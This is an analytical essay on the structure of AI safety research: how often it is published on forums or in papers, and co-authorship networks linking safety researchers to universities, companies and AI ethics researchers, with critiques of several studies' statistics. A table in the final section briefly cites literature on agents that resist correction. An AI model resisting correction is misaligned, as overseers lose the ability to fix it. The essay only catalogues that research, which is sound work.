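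People on the forums cite a figure that about half of alignment researchers share their work mainly on the Alignment Forum. The figure comes from a survey with 22 responses, described in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* (Thibodeau et al., 2022), so "about half" means roughly 11 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and these respondents were volunteers who answered a post about tools for alignment researchers. Thibodeau also co-authored Kirchner's inventory, so the survey and the inventory are not fully independent.

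### Should forum posts become papers?

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to turn more posts into papers. Supporters say that preprints appear in Google Scholar, that their citations attract more readers, and that ML authors feel comfortable citing them. A consultant who wrote evidence summaries for industry and government said the summaries almost never included work missing from Google Scholar and publication repositories. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant turned a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, into a preprint. The preprint received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022.

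Submitting a post that already looks like a paper can take less than an hour. But Issa Rice logged 89 hours converting a post that had taken less than 20 hours to write up, and Manheim, the co-author, estimated that he spent another 20 to 60. Manheim thought that the added text, figures and citations improved the work but that the switch to a scholarly style did not.

ArXiv may also reject the submission. Its moderators twice rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of how a small network learns arithmetic, first as a crude PDF that they considered a blog post, and later as a properly typeset version. A paper on the same work did reach arXiv in January 2023. The analysis was in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which much of the work appeared for years on forums and company websites. Hendrycks, a safety researcher himself, advised against submitting anything that had taken less than about 300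 hours. Forum work is therefore missing from databases partly because of arXiv's standards, not only because of safety researchers' preferences.

Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, gives the best-known reasons for not publishing: safety researchers already work with everyone they want to reach, can't write ML papers, and are too busy. Transformer presents these as what safety researchers outside academia tend to say when asked, but Krueger called his account a "stylized recounting of a few conversations". In it, he urges people outside both universities and the big company labs to submit to ML venues. They concede that strangers might have useful expertise, but even when he suggests hiring help with the writing, they say nobody wants to do it.

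Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should perhaps insist on work that outsiders can read. He added, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat", because newcomers have to approach the people already working on a topic and stronger researchers are less likely to enter and outdo them. One commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another thought it more likely that people found academic writing boring and exaggerated its drawbacks, unless the drawbacks really were too great. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. The second commenter's explanation for the choice seems more plausible, but the effect on outsiders could be much the same.

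A researcher who combines neuroscience and alignment defended the forum. He argued that preparing conference papers could cut the amount of research some people got done by half or more, and said that blog posts and direct contact had brought his ideas to far more neuroscientists than papers would have. He also expected good ideas to reach ML through safety researchers in computer science departments, who already write for both audiences. If he is right, a co-authorship or citation network would show only a few authors linking the two communities, even if ideas passed freely between them.

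Another commenter, who had shown forum articles to people working in ML, described a less encouraging response. Some assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author. Others said they couldn't judge an argument that had so little connection to code or mathematics.

### How missing work biases a network

Leaving forum posts out of a citation network also removes the links between them, which can make the safety community look less inward than it is. Suppose a researcher's conference papers contain 50 references, 10 of them to other safety work. The database shows 20% of her references staying within the community. If she has also written ten posts that each link to five other safety posts, the real figure is 60 out of 100. People who write only on the forum are missing from the network altogether, so the researchers who remain are those with the strongest academic ties. Posts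 also link to mainstream papers, though, so the correction may be smaller than in this example, or even go the other way.

References from ML papers to forum posts create the opposite bias. If ML papers cite safety work 300 times and 100 of those references are to posts, a database of papers records only 200, and the communities look further apart than they are. An ML author may also read a post and cite a later preprint instead, or nothing. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, complained that, unlike the mathematics site MathOverflow, neither site offered a ready-made citation for its posts. The writer Gwern replied that a few lines of metadata on each page had been enough to get his website into Google Scholar.

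Some academic papers do cite posts. Roytburg and Miller list one from 2022 in their references, but they give the author as "Alignment Forum", so a program that matched references to people would not connect their paper to the person who wrote the post. In Kirchner and colleagues' own paper, 10 of the 54 references are to posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, though we would expect a high share in a paper about alignment research. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* reports that Google Scholar includes a few posts from the EA Forum. A commenter there thought this was because academics, himself included, had cited them.

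Unreleased work is harder to correct for. According to Transformer, around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts, and said the prospect of refusal affected which projects people started. Another former researcher said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If so, safety research is probably more likely to go unpublished than other ML research at the same company.

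Unreleased papers could make the two communities look more or less separate than they are. Leaving out a paper that safety staff wrote with colleagues who train models hides a tie between the communities, while leaving out one they wrote only with each other hides a tie within one community. Independent researchers also hold work back. Thibodeau and colleagues planned to keep most of their project private because tools that speed up alignment research might also speed up the development of more capable AI.

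Publishing outside academia has become less common since Kirchner's inventory, but it continues. A commenter on Krueger's post later noted a significant move towards academic publication over the previous two years. In late 2025, Transformer still found researchers who published first or mainly on LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Some topics, including AI control and scheming, are nearly absent from the conference papers that Silva and Oduro examined, so databases of those papers would still miss most work on these topics.

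There seems to be no published count of academic papers that cite forum posts. Searching the reference lists of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers for the forums' web addresses would be a fairly simple way to make one. The search would also catch references that, like Roytburg and Miller's, don't name the post's author.

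## Who writes safety papers together: universities, companies and nonprofits

Researchers who pick papers by hand can avoid some of the gaps in publication databases, because they can include a paper wherever it appeared. For *What holds AI safety together*, two social science PhD students at Columbia University hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and mapped who wrote with whom. They asked how universities, companies and nonprofits fit together within AI safety. This is a different question from whether safety researchers work with mainstream ML researchers, though the two are easy to confuse because universities are central to both fields.

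To collect the papers that people in the field treat as its canon, the students started from landmark papers and found more through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" page on AI safety, the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

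A commenter, josh l, urged the two students to state this criterion openly. One of them, Anna Thieser, replied that every purposive sample (one chosen by judgement rather than at random) is opinionated, and asked which people or institutions would balance theirs. Her reply is a reasonable defence of a study of what insiders read, but a weaker one when the study compares universities with companies, because two of the four lists come from universities and may favour university work.

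### Two ways to weight a tie

In the network of authors, where the weight of each pair is 1/√(n−1), a ten-author paper adds 15 in total, wherever its authors work.

The network of institutions uses a different formula. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the tie between the two institutions gets a weight of ln(1 + *a*×*b*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the ten authors are split five and five, the weight is ln 26, or about 3.26. If nine come from one institution and one from the other, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. The number of cross-institution author pairs falls from 25 to 9, but the weight falls by only 29% because of the logarithm.

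If all ten authors work at the same institution, the paper adds no tie to the institutional network, though it still adds 15 to the network of authors. If they come from ten different institutions, it creates 45 ties of ln 2 (about 0.69) each, or 31.2 in total, nearly ten times as much as the five–five paper adds. The institutional network therefore leaves out work done within one institution and gives great weight to papers with many institutions.

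The students call their first formula "Newman's weighting", but it divides by the square root of n−1. Newman divided by n−1 itself in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, as did Pepe (2011) in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*. In Newman's version, each author's ties from a single paper always add up to 1, so the ten-author paper adds 5 rather than 15. The students' version reduces the influence of large teams much less.

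### How connected is the canon?

More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any of them to any other. Newman found lower shares for the largest component, 57% of authors in a database of computer science preprints and 93% in biomedicine. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) reports only about 25% for a network of econophysics authors.

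Long author lists made the canon's papers more likely to be connected, though, because one shared author is enough to join two papers. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, so they average at least nine each, while Newman's computer science preprints averaged 2.2. Searching for prominent researchers also brings in several papers by the same person. A wider selection of safety papers would probably be more fragmented. Even within the single component, the students found that university and company authors formed distinct clusters.

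The students attribute the links between these clusters to a small group of people with multiple affiliations. They make up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest paths between others. Most of them changed sector in mid-career, rather than moving into industry or a nonprofit after graduate school.

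The association between multiple affiliations and high betweenness is partly built into the measures. Someone with only one paper in the corpus has a betweenness of zero, because all her co-authors have ties to one another. She is also unlikely to have multiple affiliations, since the students counted these across papers. We would therefore expect the two to go together even if changing sector made no difference.

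The students' figures suggest that most authors score zero. Less than 10% of the 1,815 authors is at most 181 people. If these people make up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile, that group has at most about 300 members, but a quarter of all the authors would be about 450. A gap like this arises when many people share the same score. The students say the pattern holds at any threshold, but that doesn't remove the problem. A fairer test would compare people who changed sector with people who stayed in one sector and wrote the same number of papers.

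### Universities at the centre, company laboratories at the edge

Elite universities lead the institutional network in eigenvector centrality. This measure gives an institution more credit for ties to others that are themselves well connected. The score x of institution i satisfies

x_i = (1/λ) × Σ_j w_ij x_j

where w_ij is the weight of the tie between institutions i and j, and λ is a constant that is the same for all of them. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it. It starts by giving every institution the same score, recalculates each score from those of its neighbours, rescales them all, and repeats this until the scores settle.

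Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have more papers in the corpus than any other institution, but they rank much lower in centrality. The students conclude that the laboratories are insular. That seems plausible, since papers written entirely in-house add no ties. But a laboratory that often worked with small nonprofits would also score low if those nonprofits had few other partners. The students don't report what share of each laboratory's papers have an outside author, which would be more informative.

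Laboratories may also have much more contact with outsiders than their joint papers suggest. Pepe asked researchers connected with a sensor-network centre in California which colleagues they had met and would greet. About half replied, and their answers gave 4,805 pairs of acquaintances, against 1,747 pairs of co-authors. Even if every pair of co-authors had met, nearly two-thirds of the acquainted pairs had never written a paper together. But many acquaintances rarely spoke, and people in a shared centre have more chances to meet than people at rival organisations.

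The universities' lead may partly reflect how people list their affiliations. One commenter noted that nonprofit training programmes such as MATS borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed this was possible and added that the programmes' participants might list the universities where they were graduate students, so work done in a setting close to industry would count as university work in the network. The students promised to check how common this is and to look for a way to identify which authors with multiple affiliations have ties to such programmes.

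The students don't say which attribute they used to calculate the institutional network's assortativity (r) of 0.087, but the context suggests the type of institution. If 40% of ties would join institutions of the same type by chance, an r of 0.087 means that about 45% do. This is hard to reconcile with the "dense, same-type clusters" that the students describe in the same network. The coefficient is also weak evidence of how often laboratory researchers write with their own colleagues, because it covers only ties between different institutions. A company could write 90% of its papers in-house without affecting r, as long as it chose its outside partners without regard to type.

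### AI safety as a trading zone

The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone" rather than a unified field. The historian Peter Galison used this term for the way theorists, experimenters and engineers in physics worked together without sharing methods or aims. The students say that universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each stays independent.

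Interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* suggest why legitimacy might be worth exchanging in a collaboration. Some interviewees doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research, and one argued that companies wanting rigorous research should be more academic. Another suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against universities because much of the research it valued had come from elsewhere.

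The trading-zone idea predates the published network. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) announced a talk that March by Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal, who had studied 168 job postings from the careers site 80,000 Hours. They called AI safety a trading zone, noting that employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with industry innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, combines the network, the job postings and a study of safety experiments. It argues that the field's ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception.

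The co-authorship network is consistent with the idea of trade between institutions but doesn't test it. Joint papers show that people in different sectors worked together, not what their employers exchanged. Measuring that would require data on grants, contracts and access to computing power. When the same researchers move between universities and companies, that looks more like a shared job market than trade between independent institutions.

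The students agreed with commenters that a larger and less selective corpus would be an important check, and said they planned to try one eventually. The conference paper still describes a purposive corpus, and as of December 2026 the students don't appear to have published a larger network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built a larger corpus close to what the commenters proposed, but used it to study how safety research relates to AI ethics.

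A larger corpus of safety papers still wouldn't show whether safety researchers work with ML researchers who do no safety work. If a Berkeley professor and an Anthropic employee who have both spent their careers on alignment write a paper together, it links a university to a company, but both researchers belong to the safety community. An alignment researcher at Google who writes with a colleague there who works on faster training does link the two communities, even though they share an employer. The students could look for co-authorships like this by collecting everything their 1,815 authors have published and counting the co-authors who have no safety papers.

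### How often universities and companies write together in AI

A commenter asked for a similar map of capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Thieser replied that the students wanted a comparison and had first considered another area of computer science or another technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain mechanism design. She thought capabilities research would make a richer comparison but would be less useful for judging whether AI safety's position between sectors is typical.

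Two studies of AI research in general provide a partial baseline. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 preprints from arXiv's AI category and had a language model classify the affiliations. The model could not place a large share of the papers, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand for each year and assumed the rest had the same mix of affiliations.

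| Year | Preprints | Joint university–company papers identified | Joint papers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 2,528 (20%) | 3,332 (27%) |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 3,186 (22%) | 3,985 (27%) |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 4,623 (21%) | 5,370 (25%) |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 6,412 (19%) | 8,356 (25%) |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 7,441 (17%) | 12,380 (28%) |

About a quarter of AI preprints had authors from both sectors. The trend is unclear because the identified share fell after 2022, while the corrected share was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2021, and the difference depends on samples of 50 papers.

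Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the share of papers with both university and company authors to the share expected by chance. If a share p of authors work at universities and the rest at companies, a paper with k authors picked at random includes both kinds with probability 1 − p^k − (1−p)^k. With five authors and p = 0.7, close to what their figures imply, this is 83%. In most months the actual share was 0.23 to 0.37 times the expected share, or 0.33 to 0.47 times after the correction. They conclude that the divide between the sectors is deepening, although the ratio stayed fairly stable.

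The ratio could be this low even if the sectors don't avoid each other, because researchers mostly write with people at their own institution. If we divided universities into two groups at random, papers with authors from both groups would also be much rarer than the formula predicts. The percentage of joint papers is therefore a better baseline for safety research than the comparison with chance.

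But the percentage depends heavily on the source. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) read the affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 joint industry-academic papers, or 9.3%. The share began to rise around 2017 or 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. They counted companies as industry and everything else as academic, which would put a safety nonprofit such as Redwood Research in the same category as Harvard.

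The Columbia students don't report what share of their 200 papers have both university and company authors, so we can't yet say whether safety is above or below either baseline. A fair comparison would also have to allow for team size, because a longer author list is more likely to include both sectors. The preprints averaged 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, compared with at least nine in the canon.

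### Landmark papers and reports with a hundred contributors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is probably the best-known paper to link the safety community with mainstream ML. Its authors came from a company, two universities and a nonprofit: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI, which had no for-profit arm until 2019. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded a nonprofit for alignment research. A study that labelled people by their later careers would therefore put most of these ties within the safety community, while one that used their 2016 employers might count them as mainstream ML.

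More recent joint papers often come from meetings or official panels. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) is the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety. Its 20 authors list 15 organisations, including Columbia, Princeton, Stanford, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Under the students' formula, this paper would add about 99 to the institutional network, about 30 times as much as the ten-author paper split five and five.

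The International AI Safety Report, led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is larger still. The 2025 edition drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*), and the 2026 edition had more than 100. The report shows that people from many institutions were willing to contribute to the same document, but a contributor may have advised on one chapter and never spoken to most of the other contributors.

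An unweighted network counts all of a paper's authors as collaborators. The table shows how much a paper adds to the co-authorship network under each weighting.

| Authors on the paper | Unweighted ties | Total weight with 1/√(n−1) | Total weight with Newman's 1/(n−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 497 | 50 |

Suppose a corpus has 199 papers with ten authors each and one report with a hundred authors, and no two people appear together more than once. The report would account for 36% of all ties in the unweighted network, 14% of the total weight under the students' weighting, and 5% under Newman's.

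The report would also shorten paths between authors. Every contributor would be one step from every other, and any two people who had each written with a contributor would be at most three steps apart. Weighting doesn't change this if the researcher only counts steps. Newman found a similar distortion in high-energy physics, where huge experimental teams gave authors an average of 173 collaborators in five years, compared with fewer than four in computer science. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* cites Cotta and collaborators' argument for removing conference proceedings from such networks, because the proceedings connect authors who work on different subjects.

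The students' institutional network is even more sensitive to these reports because its formula does not adjust for the number of institutions. A report with one contributor from each of a hundred institutions would add over a thousand times as much weight as the five–five paper. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore also calculate centrality and assortativity without the largest reports.

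## Safety and ethics researchers: co-authorship and subject matter

Roytburg and Miller studied how the safety community relates to AI ethics researchers, with whom it has a history of public quarrels. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from harms that people already suffer. Critics of AI ethics object that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think these disagreements have led to a lack of joint work between the two groups. They posted their results in December 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published them in its conference proceedings in July 2026.

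### Who counts as a safety or an ethics author

The initial 102,329 papers came from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI and ML conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five were natural language processing outlets, and three were specialised conferences (AIES, FAccT and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy ML). The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet out. After the keyword and language-model filters, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained.

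Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". An author's score combines the scores of all their papers in the corpus.

| Label | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
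|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| Total | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller used a language model to decide whether a paper belonged in the corpus. The model also had to name one of the two fields, but they labelled the papers solely by counting keywords from their safety and ethics lists. The lists divide some subjects rather arbitrarily. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so the phrase "AI transparency" alone could make a paper mixed. "Data privacy" is on the ethics list, whereas *AI Safety for Everyone* treats privacy violations as a safety risk. Such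 disagreements are unsurprising because researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out.

Among authors with two or more papers, 51% are mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two fully separate communities. If all authors stuck to one side and became mixed only through the occasional mixed paper, about 18% of those with two papers would be mixed, and 26% of those with three. If authors picked their papers from the corpus at random, the figures would be 59% and 81%. The actual share suggests that authors specialise, but far from completely. However, a single keyword is enough to make an author mixed, so a robustness specialist whose tenth abstract mentions "transparency" gets the same label as someone who divides her time evenly between the two sides.

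### What the 83.1% measures

Roytburg and Miller built their author network from the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They excluded people with only one paper because including them would make the network too sparse and distort its homophily, the share of ties within a group. They found a homophily of 83.1% and concluded that more than four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

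The overall figure is higher than the figures for both groups, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because the three percentages have different denominators. Suppose the network has 100 ties, of which 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups. In total, 83 of the 100 ties are within a group. Of the 64 ties that involve a safety author, 47 (73%) stay within safety, and of the 53 that involve an ethics author, 36 (68%) stay within ethics. Both groups' denominators include the 17 cross ties, but the total counts them only once. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, all ten sets of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report.

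This leaves no separate category for ties with mixed authors, who make up half the network. Roytburg and Miller can't have left these authors out, because homophily among pure authors is 100% by definition. A pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any of her papers, so anyone who writes a paper with her picks up at least one safety keyword and can't be a pure ethics author. The 17 cross ties must therefore involve mixed authors who were assigned to one side, perhaps by whether their score was above or below one half. Roytburg and Miller don't explain the rule, though they have published their code and data. The 83.1% therefore describes authors who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have used keywords from both lists.

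With the ties divided this way, about 51% of them would fall within a group by chance. The assortativity coefficient r, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete separation, is about 0.66. That is a strong divide, slightly stronger than the racial divide in Newman's data on sexual partnerships in San Francisco.

Part of the agreement between co-authors' labels comes from the method, because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose two authors have written one paper together and one paper each with other people, and a coin toss decides whether each of the three papers is about safety or ethics. Each author gets the same label as the joint paper three times out of four, because her other paper matches it half the time and otherwise creates a draw, which we settle with another toss. The two authors therefore share a label 62.5% of the time, rather than the 50%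 we would expect if their labels were independent. A better test would label the co-authors in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids the problem because each paper's label comes from its own text and doesn't depend on the ties. The points in this network are papers, and a tie joins two papers that share an author. Homophily is 71.2%, which Roytburg and Miller call "slightly less pronounced". But their figures imply that of every 100 ties, 25 join two safety papers, 46 join two ethics papers and 29 join one of each. About 52 would fall within a group by chance, so r is only about 0.40. More than half the ties that involve a safety paper lead to an ethics paper.

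Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference between the networks to a small number of bridge authors, who write one paper with each community. There are 2,328 mixed authors, which is not a small number, though many of them may have used only a word or two from the other side. In the paper network, someone with ten papers creates 45 ties and someone with two creates one, so the r of 0.40 reflects prolific authors more than typical ones.

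It's also unclear how unusual either value is. About a third of the 6,442 papers came from language-processing outlets and a fifth from AIES and FAccT. If safety and ethics papers are spread unevenly across these venues, some of the separation may be the ordinary separation between researchers who study language, those who study learning algorithms, and the lawyers and social scientists who publish at ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller could check this by running the same analysis on two other topics in their original 102,329 papers, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning. If the result for those topics were also 83%, the separation between safety and ethics would need little further explanation.

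They tested the effect of removing the 400 authors with the most co-authors, about 9% of the network. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, and r rose to about 0.81, so well-connected authors hold a disproportionate share of the ties between safety and ethics. But these authors have usually written more papers, which gives them more chances to work on both subjects. The remaining authors have fewer papers, so each joint paper has more influence on their labels. In the coin-toss example, co-authors with ten papers each, one of them joint, would land on the same side only 53% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those with two papers each. Some of the rise would therefore occur even if nobody had a special role in connecting the two fields.

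Removing the best-connected papers has less effect. Taking out 400 raises homophily in the paper network from 71.2% to 74.7%. Homophily rises from 46.5% to 62.0% for safety papers but falls from 61.6% to 56.7% for ethics papers.

### Steps between authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate safety authors from ethics authors. They acknowledge that the average path lengths within and between the groups are similar, so they emphasise the share of pairs within a given number of steps. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffle the labels. The preprint's appendix has the corresponding figures for pairs within each group.

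| Within | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, a random ethics author is more likely to be connected to a random safety author than to another ethics author. The ethics authors may be more scattered, with many small teams that share few co-authors. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-group figure with the average of the two within-group figures, 19.3%, which hides the lower figure among ethics authors. By seven steps, the difference between the cross-group figure and the average is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

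The 21.5% for shuffled labels is also puzzling. If shuffling only exchanged labels between safety and ethics authors, any pair could become a cross-group pair, and the result should be close to the average for all three kinds of pair, which is about 18.6% given the numbers of pure authors in the network. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections. If so, the divide itself accounts for a deficit of less than two percentage points rather than nearly five. The evidence for separation is clearer at three steps, where cross-group pairs are the rarest of the three kinds.

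### Do a few authors hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people. They ranked authors by number of co-authors and calculated what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through the highest-ranked authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. They then removed the best-connected authors and recalculated. The table compares the real network with copies that have shuffled labels and copies that have rewired ties.

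| Authors removed | Top 1%: real | Top 1%: shuffled | Top 1%: rewired | Top 5%: real | Top 5%: shuffled | Top 5%: rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

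The copies with shuffled labels are the relevant comparison for a claim about the divide, because a "cross-group" path in them is just a path between two random people. The top 1% are on 52.9% of those paths and the top 5% are on 86.4%. The divide between safety and ethics therefore accounts for at most about five percentage points of the top 1%'s share in the real network and two points of the top 5%'s. The rest comes from the network as a whole, in which well-connected people are on most of the shortest paths between any two people. The lower figures in the rewired copies show that the real network has unusually strong hubs, but not that those hubs have much to do with safety and ethics.

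Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share drops to 0.0% after they remove 100 authors. But the same happens in both sets of randomised copies. The likely reason is that they removed the people whose paths they were counting, which left no paths to count.

Roytburg and Miller write that the drop "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but their table shows the opposite for the top 5%. Removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled copies and 59 in the rewired ones. A falling share also doesn't mean that people have lost contact, since paths may have moved to other authors. To test fragility, they would have to count how many safety–ethics pairs remain connected after each removal and compare that with pairs inside each group.

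According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the table that seems to support this ranks authors, not papers. The difference matters to anyone acting on the result, because a funder could fairly easily pay for more joint papers but would find it much harder to produce another 200 people with that many co-authors.

The divide is still real. Even the paper network has an r of about 0.40, and half of the authors with several papers never used a keyword from the other side. But the evidence for two groups that lean in different directions is much stronger than the evidence that only a few brokers connect them.

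A co-authorship network also can't show whether the groups read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller still chose co-authorship over citations because they preferred direct evidence of collaboration, and for two practical reasons. AI papers tend to have several authors, which makes the network dense, and citations run in one direction, which complicates measures of separation. The students who wrote *What holds AI safety together* also considered citations but decided against them, partly because they found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of posts and preprints.

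### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of safety and ethics papers in March 2026, using only titles and abstracts. They did not examine co-authorship. Their ethics corpus contains 1,770 papers going back to 2018, 833 from AIES and 937 from FAccT. Their 1,780 safety papers come from their own earlier review and from a list of organisations and individuals. The list includes Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Meta, Google Research and the research institute RAND.

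To find distinctive words, they calculated how much more likely each word was to appear in one corpus than in the other, with a correction to stop rare words from dominating. The distinctive words in the ethics papers concern bias, fairness, injustice, facial recognition and recourse, which is a person's ability to get an automated decision changed. Those in the safety papers concern reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks, robustness and catastrophic risk. The safety papers are also almost alone in mentioning recent methods such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

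Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, better shows how varied safety research is. They searched for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" and added others by following references, for a total of 2,783 candidates. They kept 383 whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI and whose results applied beyond one narrow use. The search ended in November 2023.

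| Risk addressed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noisy data and outliers | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including opaque models | 72 |
| Misspecified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control, including misaligned goals | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration by learning agents | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Data that change over time | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, including existential risk | 20 |

Some papers count under more than one risk. The last group includes work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and arguments about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, stressed that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with human extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing risk. Part of this breadth comes from the search terms, since "robust" also returns a lot of work on noisy data. Still, the review is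 good evidence against equating the published safety literature with the subject of the public dispute. The largest cluster of terms in the abstracts concerned people, health and society, and it included trust and accountability, which are also central to AI ethics.

For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three risks. Bias in automated decisions was by far the most common risk in the ethics corpus, with 843 papers, nearly half the total. The annotator also labelled every paper using the two lists combined. The researchers took it as a sign of overlap when a FAccT paper received a risk from the safety list or a safety paper received one from the ethics list.

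They found seven risks that both fields study: models that nobody can interpret, poorly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, data that change after training, and malicious use. The fields also share several remedies. For example, both try to learn human values and preferences, and both use explanation methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a model's output.

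Safety and ethics researchers often study the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help people understand a decision and hold someone accountable for it, while safety researchers want to detect and prevent failures inside the model. When they study models that anyone can download, ethics researchers tend to focus on who is responsible for the models, and safety researchers on how people might misuse them. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do.

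These differences count against Roytburg and Miller's suggestion that, because the fields overlap in subject matter, the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual. They therefore recommend joint conference tracks, shared benchmarks and mixed review panels. But two people can both work on interpretability and still find each other's methods of little use. A joint track would help researchers who had never met much more than those who had met and disagreed about what an explanation is for.

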